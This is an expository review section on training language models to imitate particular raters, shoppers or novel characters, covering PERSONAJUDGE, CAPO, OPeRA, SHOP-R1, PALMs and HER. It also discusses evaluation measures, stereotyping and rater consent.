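An automated judge usually stands in for raters in general. A *role-playing agent* is instead meant to choose as one particular rater would, shop as a real customer would, or talk like a character in a novel. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with choices that raters or shoppers made but that were held out of training, and those people can also explain their choices. A fictional character such as Elizabeth Bennet makes no new choices, so readers have to judge whether a reply sounds like her.

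### Predicting one rater's choices

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He et al.) tested whether a rater's past labels and reasons help a model predict the same rater's next label. The 32 raters were professionals from a company's in-house team. Twenty-one of them each compared 100 pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, and 21 each compared 100 pairs for harmlessness, with ten raters doing both. They could prefer either reply or choose "neutral", and they later commented aloud on a replay of each judgment.

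Without training a model, the researchers put one, two, four or eight of a rater's past judgments in a prompt and had the model predict that rater's labels on 60 other pairs. The model first predicted whether the rater would have a preference and, if so, which reply they would prefer. The table averages the results over four models and all four numbers of past judgments.

| What the prompt contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
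|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labels and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Labels, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Labels and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| No model: always guess the rater's most frequent label | 49.9% | 46.8% |

Adding spoken reasons to the labels raised accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, but only the helpfulness gain is statistically significant. Adding logs lowered accuracy, with or without reasons. The logs listed raw mouse movements, clicks and scrolls with screen coordinates, which may be a poor format for a language model. He et al. suggest that summaries, such as how often a rater reread a reply, might work better.

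In the study's best-known result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, when given eight examples and spoken reasons. In the same setting, it gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. But this was one of 64 settings. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three settings on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significantly better than the same model without examples.

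Much of the difficulty comes from the neutral option. Raters chose it for 44% of the harmlessness pairs, but models without examples chose it only about 1% to 2% of the time. When a rater had a preference, these models picked the preferred side about four times out of five. They matched one rater's labels in only 5% to 18% of cases, so this rater must have been neutral nearly always. With four examples, accuracy for this rater rose to 78%. Some of the overall gain therefore comes from learning that a rater may have no preference, which is useful but provides little information about the rater's values.

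The prompts also contained equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples wherever possible, so they didn't show how often a rater stayed neutral. Averaged over all settings, the model's predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the rater's most frequent label. Adding a line such as "this rater is neutral about 60% of the time" would be an easy improvement to test.

The models did learn something about individuals. Their predictions were 2.8 points better on harmlessness and 4.4 points better on helpfulness with a rater's own examples than with other raters' examples. On the pairs where a rater disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total, the models predicted the rater's label 37% and 36% of the time. Always predicting the majority label would score 0% on these pairs, as He and colleagues point out, but guessing at random among three options would score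 33%.

Labeling a pair took just under a minute, and commenting on it took about five minutes more. Accuracy leveled off at around four examples for each of the model's two decisions, so a project might need comments on only 8 to 16 pairs per rater, which would take each rater roughly 40 to 80 minutes. Adding comments improved accuracy by an average of two or three points over labels alone.

### Learning what makes a rater distinctive

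In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce the label and explanation a particular rater would give. They used VariErr, whose four raters explained every label, and a second dataset in which four raters scored how closely pairs of sentences are related and explained their scores.

The researchers first checked whether the raters were different enough to imitate. A program converted each VariErr label and explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another vector represented the sentence pair itself. Much of any explanation just repeats what the sentences are about, so the researchers removed the part that the two vectors had in common:

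$$e' = e - (e \cdot c)\,c$$

Here $e$ is the vector for the label and explanation, $c$ is the vector for the sentence pair, and both have length 1. A simple classifier then predicted which of the four raters had written the explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for random guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 explanations by the same rater.

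Averaging the vectors of a rater's explanations helps because the subject changes from item to item while the rater's habits stay the same. Suppose a rater tends to point out what a text leaves unsaid. The vector for that rater's explanation about the price of newspaper preprints mostly reflects newspapers and prices. Averaging 50 explanations largely cancels out the subjects and leaves the habit. If the items are unrelated, the variation due to subject shrinks by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50).

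Some of the habits are simple. One rater wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words like "might" and "could". Some habits concern the label, which is part of the text the program converted. For example, one rater chose "neutral" more often than the others. The 96.4% also applies to a choice among only four raters, and picking one out of hundreds would be much harder. The test groups also overlapped, because the researchers drew them all from the same 250 items.

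To imitate a rater, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on that rater's labels and explanations, with a separate set of added weights for each person. They then used a method they call *cross-annotator preference optimization* (CAPO), a version of DPO. For each item, the chosen response is what the target rater wrote, and the rejected response is what another rater wrote about the same item. The loss is

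$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(z^+) - r(z^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(z) = \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$$

The target rater's response to item $x$ is $z^+$, and the other rater's is $z^-$. $\pi$ is a response's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. So $r$ measures how much more likely training has made the response. The constant $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference.

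At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both values of $r$ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises $r$ to 2 for the target's response and lowers it to −1 for the other, the loss falls to 0.55 with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

When a model is trained to act as a particular rater, user or character, the rejected response in each preference pair is a good response from someone else, whereas in ordinary preference training it is a worse response. In the ibuprofen example, two raters who both prefer reply A might give different reasons, one writing "B is wrong about the interaction" and the other "A sounds kinder". A model of either rater would learn to prefer that rater's explanation to the other's. On VariErr, the researchers paired only responses with the same label, so that the model had to learn from the explanations.

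The table shows results on VariErr for Qwen3-4B, the better of the two models at predicting labels. The middle column shows the average probability a classifier assigned to the right rater when given the model's responses in groups. For the last column, another language model received one response at a time and predicted which of the four raters' real responses that response most resembled.

| Method | Right label | Recognizable in groups | Recognized from one response |
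|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile of the rater | 49.2% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
| 50 examples in the prompt | 53.5% | 34.4% | 26.5% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then CAPO | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. CAPO made the imitations slightly more recognizable and the labels slightly less accurate. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 400 responses, so chance could explain a gap of two or three points. But recognition from a single response improved with both models on both datasets, by 1.5 to 4.8 points.

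One of the published examples shows the kind of change CAPO can make. The premise calls a man "a bad lot" and the hypothesis calls him dishonest. The real rater objected that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The fine-tuned model wrote that the man might also be a good person, which misses the rater's point, while the model trained with CAPO raised the same objection as the rater.

The study shows that a model can learn how a rater explains things. But because none of the main methods trains on labels alone, we can't tell whether the explanations help to predict the rater's labels.

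### Predicting what a shopper does next

To imitate a user, a model has to predict a sequence of actions. For the *OPeRA* dataset, Wang and colleagues used random pop-ups to ask Amazon shoppers the reasons for their actions. The 51 shoppers also answered a survey on their background, personality and shopping habits. Two-thirds of the 28,904 actions were scrolls, which the version used for testing leaves out. That version keeps 5,856 actions and 207 of the 604 reasons. Given what a shopper has done so far, a model has to predict the next action exactly, including which button the shopper clicks or what they type.

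Shoppers wrote the reasons in *OPeRA*, but two other projects used reasons written by models. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions with almost 231,000 actions. Nobody had recorded the shoppers' reasons, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one for each action after seeing the page and what the shopper did. Its prompt included a few recordings of real people thinking aloud as they shopped. In *SHOP-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on similar reasons from Claude, then used reinforcement learning without giving it any reasons to copy.

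The table shows how including the reasons changed the accuracy of the predicted actions in *OPeRA* and in Lu and colleagues' study. The data and test conditions differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Work | Model | Source of the reasons | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Shoppers | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | Shoppers | 15.7% | 15.5% |
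| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Shoppers | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| | Llama 3.3 | Shoppers | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| | Mistral-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 15.8% |

The shoppers' own reasons made almost no difference to how well the models predicted their actions. Across 902 test actions, GPT-4.1 made seven more correct predictions with the reasons and Claude made six more, while DeepSeek-R1 made two fewer and Llama four fewer. Two of the four models therefore did slightly better without the reasons, although Wang and colleagues write that removing them "consistently" hurts most models.

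However, this was a poor test of whether human reasons help. The filtered data has 207 reasons for 527 sessions, so most sessions contain no reasons at all. The models also received the reasons only in their prompts and were not trained on them. The result is better evidence that one reason every 28 actions is too few than that shoppers' reasons are useless.

Training on Claude's reasons improved accuracy for all three models that Lu and colleagues trained, but by very different amounts. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on actions alone raised accuracy from 4.3% to 16.7%, and the reasons added another 0.6 points. Llama 3.2 gained 6.5 points from the reasons, perhaps because it had learned so little from the actions alone. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on *OPeRA*, the reasons raised accuracy by 3.1 points, from 32.0% to 35.1%.

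Training on real actions also corrected some unnatural behavior. One shopper searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The trained Qwen model predicted the second search, but a Claude model without this training clicked on a product instead. Models without this training also bought things far too often, while most of the real sessions ended without a purchase. This is perhaps because developers usually train and test models on completing tasks.

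Lu and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves predictions from reasoning that mirrors human thought. They don't intend Claude's reasons to reproduce what shoppers thought, and they recommend real think-aloud data for uses such as simulated interviews. Claude also wrote each reason after seeing what the shopper did. If a shopper filters for products with at least four stars, Claude can easily write that they want something of good quality, though they may have clicked the filter by accident.

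*SHOP-R1* goes further and rewards the model for being certain of its own reasons. The measure compares the model's probabilities for each next token with an even spread over its whole vocabulary:

$$s = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N}, \qquad d_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{w} p_t(w) \log\big(K\,p_t(w)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the reason, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_t(w)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $w$ at position $t$. The sum in $d_t$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The score is 0 if the model assigns equal probability to every token, and it rises as the model becomes more confident about each token in the reason. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because real reasons are hard to collect and may omit influences that shoppers didn't notice. But a model can be very confident in a cliché like "I want to see more details", so a high score is weak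 evidence that a reason is right. When Zhang and colleagues removed this reward but still had the model write reasons, accuracy fell only from 27.7% to 26.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting the type of action.

The full method raised accuracy from 16.8% to 27.7%. By a rough calculation, four-fifths of the improvement came from better predictions of when a shopper would leave. Accuracy on these endings rose from 50% to 82%, while accuracy on clicks rose from 4.9% to 7.4% and on searches from 3.8% to 7.5%. A model one-sixth the size also reached 27.7%, recognizing 97% of the endings but getting almost everything else wrong.

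### Reasons for a whole population

Researchers who can't collect a history for each person may model a group instead. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each of the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Real people chose between two responses and gave details such as their age, education and politics, but another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote all the reasons for their choices.

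The researchers gave Qwen a person's details, the question, a response, and whether the person had chosen or rejected that response. Qwen then explained the decision using five frameworks from psychology and the study of culture, covering personality, cultural tendencies, personal values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. The researchers put these explanations before the responses and trained the models with DPO. They left the explanations out of the loss, so the models used them as context but weren't trained to write them. They reasoned that several explanations could be equally plausible, and that the models shouldn't memorize an arbitrary one. In use, the models write their own explanations before answering.

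Dey and colleagues compared the models' answers to surveys on personality, values and morality with answers from each country. They also tested the models' cultural knowledge with open questions. The scores below are averages over the five countries, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 0.63 |
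| Llama, trained on preferences without reasons | 0.63 |
| The same, with general reasons | 0.64 |
| The same, with reasons based on the five frameworks | 0.69 |

Training on people's preferences accounts for most of Llama's improvement. General reasons from a model added about 0.02, and the frameworks added another 0.04. The test probably favors the frameworks somewhat, because the personality survey measures the same five traits that Qwen used in its explanations. On morality, the framework-based reasons did slightly worse than general ones in three of the five countries.

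The models also did fairly well at predicting individual choices. On one set of personal preferences, they chose correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a leading reward model. Dey and colleagues describe Qwen's explanations as plausible accounts, not as facts about anyone's inner state. Asking some of the people in the training data for their reasons would show whether the explanations resemble what they say.

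### Fictional characters

For a character in a novel, "reasons" can mean the character's motives, which the author may have described, or a reader's reasons for thinking that a reply is in or out of character. Only the reader's reasons are a rater's rationale. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HER*, trained a role-playing model with both kinds of reasoning, and a language model wrote nearly all of that reasoning.

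The training data builds on CoSER, a collection of dialogues from novels that already includes some short inner thoughts. A stronger model expanded these into *role thinking*, the character's first-person thoughts. In one example, Elizabeth Bennet wonders why Mr. Darcy is looking at her the way he does. The same model also wrote *system thinking*, a hidden third-person plan for how to play the scene, such as staying polite and deflecting with irony. It drafted the plan from the earlier dialogue, then revised it using what the character actually said next, so the finished plan is another explanation written with access to the answer.

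To improve the role-play further, Du and colleagues trained a generative reward model on critiques. They built it as follows:

1. A language model compared 300,000 pairs of simulated replies and wrote a few principles for each, such as showing consistent emotions. This produced 36,373 different principles.
2. The researchers grouped these into 140 candidates, and experts edited the list down to 51.
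3. A language model used the list to write a critique of each new pair and choose the better reply.
4. The reward model learned to imitate these critiques. Reinforcement then gave it 1 for choosing the same reply as the language model and −1 for a different choice.
5. The role-playing model wrote new replies, which the reward model compared with those of an earlier version. It earned 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

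The experts' edits to the principles are the closest thing to a human rationale in this process. Experts also supplied labels for checking the results, and the language model's choices agreed with theirs on about 80% of 50 test cases. Most disagreements were over subtle emotion and style.

When the reward model was trained on an unbalanced mix of data, 94% of its critiques claimed that one reply was better on every principle. Real comparisons usually involve some trade-offs, so the model was presumably picking a winner and then filling in reasons to match. With more carefully balanced data, the share fell to 29%, and accuracy on 800 test pairs rose from 69.9% to 74.0%.

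The hidden plans raised the role-playing model's average score on a CoSER test from 48.6 to 50.9 out of 100, and training with the reward model raised it to 53.1. Another language model gave these scores, so they don't measure how much of the improvement human readers would notice.

RM-NLHF came from a team that works on role-play, but the human critiques it used came from HelpSteer3's ordinary chatbot tasks. For role-play, readers would need to compare replies from the same character and explain their choices. A comment such as "Elizabeth would never apologize this quickly" points to a specific fault that a general principle about consistency could easily leave out. Readers who know the novel would probably write more useful comments than those who have seen only a short description of the character, just as pharmacists notice more in the ibuprofen replies.

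### Testing an imitation

A model can predict a rater's decision without matching the rater in other ways, so Chen and colleagues measure three things: whether the model gives the rater's label, whether its explanation resembles the one the rater wrote, and whether the rater is recognizable across many responses. In the ibuprofen example, a model could predict that a rater will choose reply A, give the wrong reason, and still write in the rater's style.

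Similar wording is weak evidence of a good imitation, because explanations of the same item discuss the same sentences and so share many words even when different people wrote them. On VariErr, fine-tuning and CAPO scored almost the same on overlap with the rater's text (0.283 and 0.281) but differed in recognizability.

For style, Chen and colleagues use a score that compares the imitation with the real person:

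$$\text{Imitation score} = \frac{C(\text{imitation}) - C(\text{others})}{C(\text{real}) - C(\text{others})}$$

$C$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the target rater, and "others" means the same method's imitations of other raters. Suppose the classifier gives an average of 0.9 to the rater's real explanations, 0.3 to imitations of other people, and 0.84 to imitations of this rater. The score is (0.84 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.9. If the imitations of this rater got 0.96, the score would be 1.1, and they would be more recognizable than the rater's real explanations. Chen and colleagues rightly treat a score above 1 as exaggeration, as when a rater uses "might" in a third of their explanations and the imitations use it in all of them.

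Comparing a model with a simple baseline is as important as using a sophisticated measure. PERSONAJUDGE looks more successful when compared with a judge given no examples than when compared with a baseline that guesses each rater's usual label. Raters also sometimes judge the same item differently the second time, as the experts who scored business proposals twice did, so even a perfect model would miss some labels. He and colleagues didn't ask their raters to repeat any judgments, so the highest possible accuracy is unknown.

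None of these measures tests whether a model imitating a rater shares that rater's reasons. PERSONAJUDGE has the data to test this, because its raters commented on the held-out pairs. Researchers could have a model predict each label and list its reasons, then calculate the rationale consistency between those reasons and the rater's comments.

### Stereotypes and consent

A model with little information about a person may rely on its associations with people of the same age, sex or country. The available results suggest that a short description is a poor substitute for a record of the person's past actions or responses. In *OPeRA*, adding a shopper's survey profile didn't help any of the four models predict the exact action more accurately, although it often helped them predict the general type of action. On VariErr, a profile that a model wrote from 50 of a rater's responses did worse than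 the responses themselves.

Models of populations carry a greater risk because they have only demographic details to work from. If Qwen associates older Italians with valuing tradition, it can attribute many of their choices to tradition, including choices they made for other reasons. Training on these explanations could strengthen the association. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one population hides differences of region, language and class. A model can match a country's average on a survey and still be wrong about most of the people who differ from that average. The researchers also translated all non-English text into English, which may have removed some of what makes people in each country distinctive.

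Consent is fairly clear when researchers record people for the purpose of simulating them. The raters in He and colleagues' study were told its goals and could withdraw without penalty. The shoppers behind Lu and colleagues' data had joined a test program and agreed to data collection. This consent is weaker, because someone can agree to let a company record their clicks without expecting it to build a model of how they shop. The VariErr raters wrote their explanations for a study of labeling errors, two years before other researchers trained models to imitate them. Chen and colleagues write that such models need appropriate consent, but they don't say in their ethics statement whether these four raters gave it.

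Removing raters' names offers limited protection once they have written enough. The classifier that identified VariErr's raters from 50 explanations was trained without their names, using only information about which texts came from the same person. If one of them had also written reviews under a real name, a similar program might be able to match those reviews to the explanations. Matching would be less reliable with thousands of possible authors, but a professional rater may write far more than 50 explanations.

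A project should ask raters separately whether it may record their reasons and whether it may train a model to act like them. It should also tell them what the model will do, particularly if it might replace some of their paid work. If a rater later withdraws, removing their data is easiest when each rater's data is kept separate. The project can then delete that rater's examples from a prompt or, with Chen and colleagues' design, the weights added for that rater. CAPO makes this a little harder because it also uses each rater's responses as rejected examples when training the other raters' models.
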